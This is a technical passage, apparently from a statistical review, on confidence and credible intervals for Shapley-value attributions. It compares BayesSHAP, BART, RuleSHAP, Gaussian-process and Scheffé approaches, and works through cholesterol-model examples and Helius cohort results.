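*RoSHAP* (2026) describes studies that summarise attributions across resamples or cross-validation folds using averages, selection frequencies or ranks. The spread across folds cannot be used as a standard error, because the training sets overlap. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people, so the standard deviation of a regression attribution across folds is only about a third of its standard error.

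### Background and sampling error

The intervals for A, B and C treat the mean of the product, 0.25, as known. With 1,000 background rows, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.033. Multiplying this by half the interaction coefficient gives an error of 0.0065 in each attribution. The means of age and BMI also have sampling error, so even if C is exactly 50, we don't know exactly how far C is from the population's mean age.

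| Source of error | Standard error for A's age | Standard error for C's age |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| Mean of the product, 1,000 rows | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |
| All background means, 1,000 rows | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Sampling 100 random orderings | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The third row adds the uncertainty in the background means. If the regression is correct and we fit it by least squares, the errors in the coefficients and in the background means are uncorrelated, even when we estimate both from the same people, so we can add their variances. For A, the standard error stays at 0.071. For C, it rises from 0.010 to 0.015, and the interval widens to between −0.08 and −0.02.

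Spadaccini and colleagues consider the background error negligible at the sample sizes their model needs. That is reasonable for most people, but for someone whose value of the variable is close to average, the background may contribute more error than the coefficients. We can leave out the background error if we are comparing the person with exactly these 1,000 people, but we have to include it if we are comparing the person with the population those 1,000 come from.

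*The Explanation Game* (2019) gives a way to estimate this error when there is no formula. A marginal attribution is an average of baseline attributions, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of reference people. In the earlier example with sixteen reference people, the baseline attributions of A's age took the values 0, −0.20 and 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With 1,000 reference people in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.009, which is consistent with the table.

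If we have to sample coalitions, Monte Carlo error adds a further variance. Chau and colleagues add this to the variance from the model in one version of their method, using the measure of sampling error from an earlier method, BayesSHAP. They compared the two variances on California house prices, with eight variables. The model variance differed between variables, but the sampling variance was the same for all eight because it describes the estimation as a whole.

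The BayesSHAP measure has a drawback for models with interactions because it depends on how badly a sum of separate effects fits the coalition values, and this misfit remains even if we include every coalition. For A, the regression on all coalitions gives the exact attributions but still leaves residuals of 0.15. Repeating the sampling and seeing how much the results vary is a more direct measure.

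*Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (Heese, Mücke and colleagues, 2023) studies coalition values that change each time we compute them, for example because training the model involves random steps. If the noise has the same mean for every coalition, it leaves the expected attribution unchanged. We can then evaluate each coalition several times and form an ordinary confidence interval around the average.

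Heese and colleagues also use the term "intrinsic uncertainty" for the variance of a variable's contributions across coalitions. For A's age, the standard deviation of these contributions is the 0.15 from permutation sampling. It reflects the interaction between age and BMI and would be the same even if we knew the coefficients perfectly, so it does not belong in an interval for the attribution.

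### Errors outside the interval

Even a correctly computed interval can be far from the truth if the model has the wrong form. Suppose cholesterol also depends on the square of age, with a coefficient of 0.10, but we fit the regression without this term. C's true attribution for age is then −0.15. If age and BMI are jointly Gaussian, the interaction coefficient absorbs part of the missing term and rises to 0.447, which gives C an attribution of −0.06. With more data, the interval would shrink around −0.06, not −0.15. Robust standard errors don't help, because they only correct the uncertainty around the wrong value.

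Van de Wiel and colleagues suggest running the usual regression diagnostics and comparing the regression's predictions with those of a more flexible method, such as the random forest they used for the Helius data. If the regression predicts clearly worse, it probably has the wrong form. They also caution that adding curves or transformations after looking at the data can invalidate the intervals, although the effect may be limited in large samples.

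Selecting variables and testing them on the same data has a similar effect. Spadaccini and colleagues measured it in a simulation of 100 datasets, each with 1,000 people, five variables with real effects and 25 noise variables. They fitted boosted trees, selected the eight variables with the largest average absolute Shapley values, and tested these in a linear regression on the same people. Noise variables reached the regression 309 times and were significant 68 times, a rate of 22 per cent instead of 5, because the noise variables selected are those that happen to fit the sample. Using separate people for selection and testing avoids the problem but leaves fewer people for each.

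Shrinkage can push an attribution away from zero, and this bias is harder to notice because shrinkage seems cautious. Suppose the least-squares estimates equal the true values, and an overly strong prior halves the interaction coefficient to 0.20 while leaving the main effect alone. A's attribution for age rises from 0.05 to 0.30 − 0.125 = 0.175, because the interaction no longer cancels most of the main effect. The credible interval runs from 0.055 to 0.295, so it excludes zero, which would suggest a clear positive contribution, and just excludes the true value. The bootstrap would not correct this, because each refit has the same bias.

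The interval also doesn't account for the choice of value function. The conditional attribution is a weighted sum of coefficients too, if we treat the conditional distributions as known. Under the Gaussian assumption, the weights for A's age are 1.125 on $\beta_1$, 0.125 on $\beta_2$ and −0.625 on $\beta_{12}$. The conditional attribution is 0.0875, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.24. This interval overlaps heavily with the marginal one, although the two attributions estimate different quantities.

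### Attribution intervals in the Helius cohort

Van de Wiel and colleagues used posterior draws to compute intervals for the cholesterol model. They fitted their linked-shrinkage model, Bayint, to data from 1,000 people and calculated the attributions of age and of one noise variable for 100 other people. Most of the 95 per cent credible intervals for age excluded zero, while all 100 for the noise variable included it. People of similar age could have quite different attributions for age, and interactions mattered most for those furthest from the general trend.

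The noise variable is a useful check, but its 100 correct intervals are weaker evidence than they may seem because they all depend on the same few coefficients from one training set. Without interactions, each person's attribution for the noise variable would be the same coefficient times that person's value, so the intervals would either all include zero or all exclude it. The prior also makes false detections less likely by pulling the noise coefficients towards zero, but this does not show that the intervals would cover a real effect.

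In a second analysis, Van de Wiel and colleagues tested coverage directly by fitting the model to 500 training sets from the cohort and computing intervals for 200 test people. They treated the attributions from the full-cohort coefficients as the true ones. For each variable, they plotted the median and quartiles of coverage over the 200 people. They conclude that coverage was appropriate for most variables and individuals, for both cholesterol and blood pressure.

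This is the most relevant evidence we have for such intervals, and it is encouraging because it includes real effects and real correlations between variables. It has several limits, however:

- "Most" leaves room for variables and people whose intervals cover too rarely. The plots stop at the first quartile, so they do not show how bad coverage is for the worst quarter of people.
- The truth comes from the same regression formula as the estimates. The test therefore shows whether the intervals account for sampling error and shrinkage, but it cannot detect a wrong model form.
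- The training sets overlap. If each had 1,000 people, the average member of the cohort was in about 23 of them, so the 500 sets contain less information than 500 independent samples.
- Both outcomes again come from one cohort whose interactions suit the prior.

Van de Wiel and colleagues also compared the estimated attributions with the true ones. Bayint and the hierarchical lasso both did well for age, which has a strong effect. Bayint was much more accurate for one of the ethnicity indicators, which has a weaker effect. For gender, it was more accurate in some training sets but not all.

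The earlier study by van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues gives exact coverage figures, though for predictions rather than attributions. Predictions are also weighted sums of coefficients, so similar problems should arise for attributions. The study used 400 samples of 50 people, drawn from the Helius data, to predict blood pressure from 17 variables, five of them noise, without interactions.

| Method | Average coverage of 95 per cent intervals | Average width |
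|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.939 | 2.334 |
| Ridge, one penalty | 0.944 | 1.521 |
| Ridge, two penalties | 0.896 | 1.216 |
| Bayesian, one scale | 0.961 | 1.607 |
| Bayesian, two scales | 0.966 | 1.470 |
| Bayesian, one scale per coefficient | 0.971 | 2.149 |

The last method is the closest to Bayint. Its intervals were slightly too wide on average but still narrower than those of least squares. Ridge regression with two penalties had the narrowest intervals and the worst average coverage, and its coverage varied widely between people. For a tenth of them, it was 77 per cent or lower, compared with about 93 per cent for its Bayesian counterpart. Coverage may vary even more for attributions, because each one depends on fewer coefficients than a prediction does, so the coefficients' biases have less chance to cancel.

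We can run a similar check on other datasets. Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues recommend fitting a model to the data, treating its coefficients and noise variance as the truth, and simulating new outcomes many times for the same people. We can then refit the model to each simulated dataset and count how often each person's interval contains their attribution under the assumed coefficients. Like the Helius analysis, this check assumes that the form of the model is correct.

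## Intervals when the form of the interactions is not known in advance

The intervals so far assume that the regression contains the right terms. More flexible models can learn the form of the interactions from the data, but this adds uncertainty that many published intervals for Shapley values leave out. Those intervals treat one fitted model as fixed and measure only the error from estimating its attributions with a sample of coalitions.

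### Intervals for one fixed model

For A's age, sampling 25 random orderings gives a 95 per cent interval that extends about 0.06 on either side of the estimate. More computation can shrink this interval to a point, but only data from more people can narrow the interval from the coefficients, which runs from −0.09 to 0.19.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesSHAP, which gives intervals of the first kind. It treats each sampled coalition value as the sum of the known variables' attributions plus a normal error, whose variance is smaller for coalitions with a larger KernelSHAP weight. The posterior means are then KernelSHAP's estimates, and the posterior spread gives the intervals. Slack and colleagues prove that this spread shrinks to zero as the number of sampled coalitions grows. They also estimate how many samples a given precision requires,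 and halving an interval's width takes about four times as many. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the lowest precision took between 200 and 5,000 samples, depending on the image, and higher precision took up to 20,000.

One test of coverage measured how often 95 per cent intervals computed from 100 samples contained the value computed from 10,000 samples. For BayesSHAP, the rate ranged from 87.9 per cent on data about reoffending to 98.4 per cent on images of one digit. Each interval came from the same fitted model as the value it was compared with, so the intervals don't measure how much the attributions would change if we refitted the model to data on other defendants. They are useful for deciding when to stop sampling, but not for deciding whether a variable matters in the population.

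The single-fit intervals in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* have the same limit. Even a high correlation between their widths and the variation across bootstrap refits would not establish coverage, because halving the width of every interval would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Posterior draws of whole trees

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) account for uncertainty about the model more directly. BART predicts the outcome with a sum of many small decision trees and draws the trees from a posterior distribution. Each draw is a complete prediction function, and different draws can contain different interactions. Computing the attributions for every draw therefore gives intervals that include uncertainty about both the form of the model and its coefficients.

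This is the right kind of interval, but it may not have the right coverage. Spadaccini and colleagues argue that BART's complexity makes it hard to specify a prior that ensures valid coverage for the effects of single variables. In their simulations, BART often found effects where there were none. Their alternative, RuleSHAP, stays closer to a regression.

### How RuleSHAP builds its regression

RuleSHAP extends RuleFit, the method described earlier that adds yes-or-no rules from decision trees to a linear regression. The prediction is

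$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j + \sum_k a_k r_k(x),$$

where $r_k(x)$ is 1 if the person satisfies rule $k$ and 0 otherwise. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fit a Bayesian regression on the linear terms alone and keep the residuals.
2. Fit a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to these residuals. Predict each person's residual from the trees that did not use that person.
3. Fit a second forest in which every tree gets newly simulated outcomes, drawn from normal distributions around those predictions.
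4. Turn the branches of the second forest into rules that involve at most three variables.
5. Fit the linear terms and the rules together to the actual outcomes.
6. Compute every person's attributions from each posterior draw.

The first step leaves the rules to describe only what straight lines cannot. The third step addresses the use of the same outcomes both to build the rules and to estimate their coefficients. Each tree in an ordinary random forest is fitted to about 63 per cent of the people, so its rules already fit their outcomes well. If the regression then uses those outcomes again, the rules look more reliable than they are and the intervals come out too narrow. Simulating new outcomes for every tree weakens the link between the rules and the observed outcomes. In one example with simulated data, a noise variable looked significant over part of its range with rules from an ordinary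 forest, but not with rules from the modified forest.

RuleSHAP also extracts more rules from each branch. If a tree splits first on age, then on BMI, then on glucose, RuleFit takes three rules from the branch: the age condition, the age and BMI conditions together, and all three. RuleSHAP takes all seven combinations of these conditions, including BMI alone. Without that rule, the model might have to represent a simple effect of BMI as an interaction with age.

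A forest yields a great many rules, most of them useless, so the prior has to shrink them strongly without also shrinking the linear terms. RuleSHAP uses a modified horseshoe prior:

$$b_j \sim N(0,\ \gamma_j^2\,\tau_L^2\,\tau^2\sigma^2), \qquad a_k \sim N(0,\ \lambda_k^2\,\tau_R^2\,\tau^2\sigma^2).$$

Every coefficient has its own scale, $\gamma_j$ or $\lambda_k$. The linear terms share the scale $\tau_L$, the rules share $\tau_R$, and $\tau$ applies to both. HorseRule, Nalenz and Villani's earlier Bayesian version of RuleFit, has only one shared scale, $\tau$. Many useless rules then push $\tau$ towards zero, which also shrinks genuine linear effects. In RuleSHAP, the useless rules mainly lower $\tau_R$.

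The prior also favours simple rules. If a share $\bar r_k$ of people satisfy a rule with $m_k$ variables, then with HorseRule's default settings $\lambda_k$ has a half-Cauchy prior with scale

$$A_k = \frac{1}{m_k^2}\sqrt{\frac{\min(\bar r_k,\,1-\bar r_k)}{\max(\bar r_k,\,1-\bar r_k)}} .$$

A one-variable rule that half of all people satisfy has a scale of 1, the same as a linear term. A two-variable rule that 10 per cent of people satisfy has a scale of 0.08, so it needs much stronger support from the data to get a large coefficient.

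### From rules to attributions

Spadaccini and colleagues derive a direct formula for the marginal attributions of a rule. It is easiest to understand by comparing the person with one member of the background data at a time. Let $u$ be the number of conditions that only the person satisfies, and $w$ the number that only the background member satisfies. If there is a condition that neither satisfies, the rule fails for every coalition and all attributions are zero. Otherwise, the variables in the first group and those in the second each receive, respectively,

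$$\frac{(u-1)!\,w!}{(u+w)!} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{u!\,(w-1)!}{(u+w)!},$$

and a variable whose condition both people satisfy receives nothing. We average these amounts over the background data and multiply by the rule's coefficient.

We can apply this to the sixteen reference people used earlier, with the rule "age and BMI both above average" and a coefficient of 0.40. Five of them satisfy the rule. Person A is above average in age but not in BMI.

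| Background people | Number | Age | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, heavy | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Younger, heavy | 3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Lean, older or younger | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 16 | | 0.094 | −0.406 |

Multiplying by 0.40 gives about 0.04 for A's age and −0.16 for A's BMI. The two sum to −0.125, because the rule's value for A is zero and its mean is 0.40 × 5/16 = 0.125. The value for age is positive even though A fails the rule, because A meets the age condition. RuleFit's equal split, even if it were signed, would have given both variables −0.06.

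In the earlier example where RuleFit gave $x_2$ half of a rule's importance, this formula gives it almost nothing.

The fractions do not depend on the coefficients, so an attribution is again a weighted sum of coefficients, as in a regression with product terms. We can compute the fractions once for each person and rule and reuse them for all posterior draws.

### False and true detections

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Spadaccini and colleagues tested the intervals on data from a standard benchmark by Friedman:

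$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \varepsilon .$$

All variables lay between 0 and 1 and had pairwise correlations of 0.3. The noise had a variance of 100 and made up about 80 per cent of the outcome's variance, which is more realistic than the benchmark's usual 5 per cent or less. Added noise variables brought the total to 10, 30 or 50, and 100 datasets of 1,000 people were simulated for each total. A variable counted as detected if its 95 per cent credible interval excluded zero for at least one person. A noise variable therefore had 1,000 chances of being falsely detected, although these were far from independent.

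The adjusted version of HorseRule in the table takes its rules only from a random forest and shrinks linear terms less, which makes it more similar to RuleSHAP.

| Rate | Variables | BART | HorseRule, default | HorseRule, adjusted | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variables detected | 10 | 0.266 | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.048 |
| | 30 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| | 50 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
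| Real variables detected | 10 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| | 30 | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.864 | 0.888 |
| | 50 | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| False discovery rate | 10 | 0.211 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.047 |
| | 30 | 0.339 | 0.272 | 0.106 | 0.033 |
| | 50 | 0.371 | 0.365 | 0.126 | 0.040 |

The published table lists 0.010 for BART's noise variables when there are 30 variables. This must be a misprint for 0.100, since BART's false discovery rate of 0.339 implies a rate of about 0.100, and every other entry is consistent with its corresponding false discovery rate.

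With 10 variables, RuleSHAP found almost as many of the real variables as BART but flagged about 5 per cent of the noise variables, compared with more than a quarter for BART. The gap in false detections widens as noise variables are added. With 50 variables, BART made 2.8 false and 4.8 true detections per dataset, compared with 0.2 and 4.1 for RuleSHAP. RuleSHAP therefore missed about one of the five real variables per dataset, which is reasonable if following up false leads takes a lot of time or money. The comparison with the adjusted HorseRule is the most informative because the two methods differ least. RuleSHAP had fewer false detections and slightly more true ones at every size, so its way of generating rules and its separate scales seem to help.

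The test provides less information about coverage because, as with Bayint, a low number of false detections does not show that the intervals cover real effects. In a separate comparison with five datasets per sample size, RuleSHAP often estimated no effect at all for $x_3$ in small samples. The effect of $x_3$ is a symmetric curve with almost no linear part, so only rules can describe it, and the modified forest creates rules conservatively. Spadaccini and colleagues call for a thorough analysis of coverage.

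*Discovery and inference beyond linearity by integrating Bayesian regression, tree ensembles and Shapley values* is the December 2025 revision of the paper, which has since been revised again. The latest version uses density plots to show the share of people for whom a variable is significant, with samples of 500, 1,000 and 3,000. We still have to rely on the first version for error rates.

The intervals include uncertainty about the coefficients but not about which rules another sample would have produced, because all posterior draws use the same set of rules. The simulated outcomes make the rules less dependent on the particular sample, but they don't add the variation between sets of rules to the intervals. BART lets its trees vary between draws and still had more false detections, so including a source of uncertainty matters less than how well the whole procedure is calibrated.

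### Interactions in the Helius data

Spadaccini and colleagues also fitted RuleSHAP to 10,000 people from the Helius cohort, with glucose among the predictors. For blood pressure, a linear regression predicted well, and RuleSHAP relied mostly on its linear terms. Age interacted significantly with sex and with ethnicity. For cholesterol, linear regression predicted much worse, and age interacted with glucose, BMI, ethnicity and sex.

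In an ordinary linear regression for cholesterol, being female had a misleadingly small coefficient of 0.004 (p = 0.72), so an analyst would probably have dropped sex from the model. But the RuleSHAP analysis showed that the effect of age differed between women and men. Differences between women and men that go in opposite directions at different ages can cancel in a single coefficient, as the effects of BMI do in the worked model.

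Some of these interactions may not have a biological cause. The risk of diabetes changes with age, and people with a diagnosis may be less likely to join a study. Spadaccini and colleagues warn that such self-selection could by itself produce interactions like those they observed. The intervals do not account for self-selection, because they describe the population that the participants represent.

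RuleSHAP's main practical drawback is its computing time. With 20,000 posterior draws, one fit on a high-performance cluster took about 40 minutes for 300 people, six hours for 1,000 and almost five days for 5,000. Fewer draws would often be enough. Bayint takes only minutes for 1,000 people.

Rules also describe smooth interactions inefficiently. Suppose two independent standard normal variables interact through their product. Rules that split both variables at their averages can capture at most 41 per cent of the product's variance. The model needs many more rules to approximate the product closely, and each rule adds a coefficient. If products describe the interactions well, a regression with products will use the data better. RuleSHAP has the advantage when effects have thresholds or when we have no idea what form they take.

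### Attributions from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process does not need a list of terms or rules. It assumes only that people with similar values have similar expected outcomes, and a function called a kernel defines how similar two people are. Fitting it gives a distribution over regression functions, so each attribution is a random variable. Chau and colleagues derive its distribution, which is normal.

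These intervals use the conditional value function. A coalition's value is a weighted average of the regression function over the people in the sample, with more weight on those who resemble the person being explained in the coalition's variables. The resulting 95 per cent interval accounts for uncertainty about the regression function, including the form of its interactions, but not for errors in the weights, which are estimates of the conditional distributions. It accounts for the error from sampling coalitions only in the version that adds BayesSHAP's variance.

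Chau and colleagues show why the spread matters by explaining a model of breast tumours, fitted to data on 569 patients with 30 variables. For one patient, two measurements had attributions of about the same size, but one was much more uncertain. The uncertainty also affects rankings across patients. Averaging the absolute attribution over the posterior distribution moves an uncertain variable up the ranking, because large values count whether they are positive or negative. A's age has an attribution of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.071, and its average absolute value is 0.07. For a variable with an attribution of exactly zero and the same standard error, the average would still be 0.06. Taking the absolute value of the posterior mean avoids this inflation but ignores the uncertainty, so I would use it for ranking and report the intervals separately.

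The same paper has a method for predicting attributions instead of computing them. It trains a Gaussian process on some people's attributions, which can come from any model, to predict other people's. On data from 442 diabetes patients, this predicted held-out attributions better than a random forest or a neural network did. Its intervals, again of a different kind, express uncertainty about the attributions that the original method would have given. Any error in that method's model carries over to the predictions.

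None of these illustrations tests whether the intervals cover a known true attribution. The exact calculation also requires every coalition, so it becomes infeasible with many variables.

### An exact method for functional-ANOVA processes

*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* removes the need to go through all coalitions by restricting the kernel. The regression function is then a sum of components $f_T$, one for every group of variables $T$, as in functional ANOVA. The value of a coalition is the sum of all components whose variables are known, and the attribution divides each component equally among its variables:

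$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{f_T(x_T)}{|T|} .$$

With 14 variables, 8,192 components contain any given variable. But the kernel for a group is the product of its variables' kernels, multiplied by a scale shared by all groups of the same size. We need only the sum of these products over all groups of each size, which Newton's identities give without listing the groups. For example, the numbers 2 and 3 have sum 5 and sum of squares 13, so their product is (5² − 13)/2 = 6. With more numbers, a recursion gives the sum of products over all pairs, then over all triples, and so on. For $n$ people and $d$ variables, the amount of computation grows as $nd^2$, while the number of components doubles with each added variable.

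The posterior variance of an attribution is its prior variance minus the reduction due to the data. If the sample contains few people like the one we are explaining, that reduction is small and the interval stays nearly as wide as under the prior. This is a sensible way to express ignorance about the form of an interaction. But the formulas assume that the kernel's scales and the noise variance are known, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about how smooth the function is and how strong interactions of each order are. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty has the same weakness.

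The value function also differs from the ones used so far, because each component averages to zero over the separate distribution of each of its variables, as if the variables were independent. In the worked model, the components for A are 0.30 for age, 0 for BMI and −0.40 for the pair. Splitting the pair's component equally gives age 0.10 and BMI −0.20, the same as the baseline version with the reference point at the mean, whereas the marginal attributions are 0.05 and −0.25. When interacting variables are correlated, an interval from this method would be centred on a different quantity from the marginal attribution, even if the model were perfect.

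### Shapley curves

Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle, in *Shapley Curves*, define a person's attributions by the true regression function and the true distribution of the variables, rather than by a model, using the conditional value function. As the person's values change, each attribution traces out a curve. They estimate it either by fitting a separate kernel-smoothed regression for every set of variables, or by fitting one regression on all variables and averaging it over the absent ones. Their intervals come from a version of the wild bootstrap, which keeps the people fixed and simulates new outcomes by multiplying each residual by a random number. These intervals account for the sampling error of the smoothed regression without assuming products, rules or a prior.

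Estimating the intervals without assuming a form for the interactions requires more data. In a regression with a fixed list of terms, halving the typical error takes four times as many people. For a smooth function of unknown form, with $d$ variables and two continuous derivatives, the typical error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(4+d)}$. Halving it takes 8 times as many people with two variables and 512 times as many with 14. With 1,000 people and a dozen or more variables, we therefore have to assume something about the interactions to get intervals narrow enough to use. We should also check whether the attributions change much under a different assumption.

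## Judging from many intervals whether a variable matters

Explaining a 14-variable model's predictions for 1,000 people gives 14,000 intervals. In the cholesterol model, all of them come from the same 99 coefficients, so when one interval misses its true value, others tend to miss theirs too. The number of intervals that exclude zero is therefore a poor guide to whether a variable matters.

### Why a count is not a test

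Suppose a model has no interactions and all 14 variables are noise. With 1,000 intervals for each variable, we would expect 5 per cent of the 14,000 intervals, or 700, to exclude zero. All the intervals for a variable depend on one coefficient, so either all of them exclude zero or none does, and 1,000 intervals that exclude zero are no stronger evidence than one. If the 14 estimates are independent, the count is zero in 49 per cent of samples and at least 1,000 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 815. If all 14,000 intervals were independent, the standard deviation would be only 26, and a count of 800 would look like strong evidence that something matters.

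With interactions, some people's intervals for a variable can exclude zero while others' include it, because the weights on the variable's coefficients differ from person to person. In the worked model, the attribution of age depends on two coefficients. If both were zero, each person's interval would exclude zero in 5 per cent of samples, but not in the same samples for everyone. In a large population with every mix of ages and BMIs, at least one interval would exclude zero in 15 per cent of samples.

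For a variable with 14 coefficients, the corresponding limit is 99.6 per cent. A thousand people do not cover every possible set of weights, so the actual rate would be lower, but with least squares it would still be far above 5 per cent. Shrinkage lowers the rate, which helps explain why RuleSHAP flagged so few noise variables by this criterion in the experiment described earlier.

### The joint test

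The natural null hypothesis, as noted earlier, is that a variable's main effect and all its interactions are zero, which makes its attribution zero for everyone. If any of these coefficients is not zero, the attribution differs from zero for somebody, provided the variables vary enough to identify the coefficients. Let $\hat b$ be the vector of the variable's $q$ estimated coefficients and $\hat V_b$ its covariance matrix. The Wald statistic is

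$$W = \hat b'\,\hat V_b^{-1}\,\hat b .$$

In large samples, $W$ has a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. We keep the worked model's standard errors of 0.05 for each main effect and 0.08 for the interaction, with uncorrelated errors. For age, $W$ is (0.30/0.05)² + (0.40/0.08)² = 61, and for BMI it is 0 + 25 = 25. Both are far above the 5 per cent critical value of 5.99, so we reject the null hypothesis for both variables, even though BMI's main-effect coefficient is zero.

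Testing many coefficients together reduces power when only one of them matters. If a variable has a main effect of three standard errors and no interactions, a test of that coefficient alone detects it in 85 per cent of samples, while a joint test of 14 coefficients detects it in about 42 per cent. The loss is greater for a categorical variable such as ethnicity, whose joint test in the cholesterol model has 44 degrees of freedom (four main-effect coefficients and 40 interactions).

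Testing 14 variables also requires a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction is to test each variable at a level of 0.05/14, which limits the chance of any false detection to 5 per cent.

With a shrinkage prior, $W$ computed from the posterior mean and covariance does not have a chi-squared distribution. We can simulate its distribution under the null hypothesis. We fit the model without the variable, then repeatedly simulate new outcomes from that fit, refit the full model to them and recompute $W$. With the linked-shrinkage model, 200 refits would take about ten hours.

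### Intervals that hold for everyone at once

To find out for whom a variable matters, we can use Scheffé intervals, which cover the attributions of all possible people simultaneously. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any weights $a$,

$$\frac{\bigl(a'(\hat b - b)\bigr)^2}{a'V_b\,a} \;\le\; (\hat b - b)'\,V_b^{-1}\,(\hat b - b).$$

The left side is the error in one person's attribution, measured in standard errors and squared. The right side is the same for everyone and stays below the chi-squared critical value in 95 per cent of samples, so we only need to replace 1.96 with the square root of that critical value. The multiplier is $\sqrt{5.99} = 2.45$ for a variable with two coefficients and $\sqrt{23.68} = 4.87$ for one with 14.

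| Person | Variable | Attribution | Single interval | Simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Age | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 | −0.12 to 0.22 |
| B | Age | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| C | Age | −0.05 | −0.070 to −0.030 | −0.074 to −0.026 |
| A | BMI | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.11 | −0.42 to −0.08 |
| B | BMI | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| C | BMI | −0.05 | −0.070 to −0.030 | −0.074 to −0.026 |

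The conclusions stay the same, though B's interval for BMI only just excludes zero. These intervals cover everyone at once, but only for one variable at a time. Covering both variables together involves three coefficients and a multiplier of 2.80. With that multiplier, B's interval for BMI includes zero.

If any Scheffé interval excludes zero, the joint test also rejects. But the joint test can reject even when every interval includes zero, because the combination of coefficients with the strongest evidence against zero may not correspond to any real person.

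With 14 coefficients, the multiplier is 4.87 instead of 1.96, so the intervals are about 2.5 times as wide as the usual ones. Correcting for 14 variables raises the multiplier to 5.69. Much of this width is needed only for sets of weights that nobody in the sample has. If we only want to cover the 1,000 people in the sample, we can simulate errors in the coefficients many times, record the largest standardised error among those people each time, and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the multiplier, which will be smaller than 4.87. For a single patient chosen in advance, 1.96 is still correct.

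Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, use a related test for flexible models to judge whether a variable is important for anyone's treatment effect. In these models, a variable's importance is an unknown function of a person's covariates, and it usually cannot be estimated precisely enough for a standard test. They therefore average the function over similar people and test whether the smoothed function is zero everywhere. With a suitable measure of similarity, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original is. However, their Shapley values use conditional expectations, so a variable can be important merely because it correlates with one that matters.

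### The 10 per cent rule

As an informal alternative, Van de Wiel and colleagues suggest treating a variable as important if its intervals exclude zero for at least 10 per cent of people. They say this may be reasonable in practice but needs further research. The rule fits a model in which importance differs between people, but its error rate depends on the model and is unknown in general.

Without interactions, a noise variable passes in 5 per cent of samples, because its intervals either all exclude zero or all include it. In the worked model, if age had no effect and age and BMI were jointly Gaussian, age would pass in about 13 per cent of samples. Requiring only one interval to exclude zero would raise this only slightly, to 15 per cent. People with similar values have similar weights, so when one interval excludes zero, many others usually do too.

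The rule also does not measure how many people a variable matters for. With the coefficients of the worked model, the interval for age excludes zero for about 81 per cent of people. With four times the sample size and the same estimates, it would exclude zero for about 90 per cent. In a large enough sample, any variable with a nonzero coefficient would pass, however small its effect.

We could calibrate the rule with the simulation described for $W$, setting the threshold at the share of intervals that a variable with no effects exceeds in only 5 per cent of simulated samples. To describe how widely a variable matters, I would instead choose an effect size that matters in practice, say 0.10 standard deviations of cholesterol, and report the share of people whose attribution exceeds it, with an interval for that share.

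### Averages over the population

The usual summary is the mean absolute attribution, which van de Wiel and colleagues note "lacks a natural null". Like RuleFit's absolute measure, it is positive in every sample, even for a noise variable, so percentile intervals from posterior draws or bootstrap samples exclude zero. For example, if a standardised Gaussian noise variable's coefficient has a standard error of 0.05 in a model without interactions, the true value is zero but the estimate averages 0.03.

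The main-effect and interaction parts of this average do not add up to the whole, as we saw for the cholesterol model. The two parts for age, averaged over A, B and C, are 0.20 and 0.15, but the whole is only 0.18 because A's parts, 0.30 and −0.25, nearly cancel.

Squared attributions are easier to work with. If age and BMI are jointly Gaussian, the main-effect and interaction parts of age's attribution are uncorrelated, so their mean squares, 0.09 and 0.0425, add up to a mean squared attribution of 0.1325. For BMI, the mean is 0.0425, all from the interaction.

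Estimates of mean squared attributions are also too high, but with least squares the bias is known. The expected square of an estimate is the true square plus the estimate's variance. In the worked model, the variance adds 0.0042 on average for each variable. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes this bias, so the corrected estimate for a noise variable averages zero and is sometimes negative. The correction works only if the estimated coefficients are unbiased, so it fails with shrinkage or a misspecified model.

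### Correcting the bias of a flexible model

Whitehouse and colleagues treat the general case, in which a flexible method estimates the regression function. They want an interval for the mean of $|\phi_j|^p$, which is the mean absolute attribution when $p = 1$ and the mean squared attribution when $p = 2$. The obvious estimate replaces each $\phi_j$ with its fitted value and averages. Its error is roughly proportional to the error in the fitted attributions, which shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ for flexible methods. If that error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, then with 1,000 people it is about 0.10, ignoring constants, while the sampling error of the average is about 0.03. An interval based only on sampling error would then be far too narrow.

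For $p \ge 2$, they add two corrections to each fitted value. With $\hat\phi$ for the fitted attribution and $\hat\mu$ for the fitted regression function, the corrected value for two people with values $X$ and $X'$ is

$$|\hat\phi(X)|^p + \hat\gamma(X)\,\bigl\{\hat\psi(X,X') - \hat\phi(X)\bigr\} + \hat\alpha(X')\,\bigl\{Y' - \hat\mu(X')\bigr\}.$$

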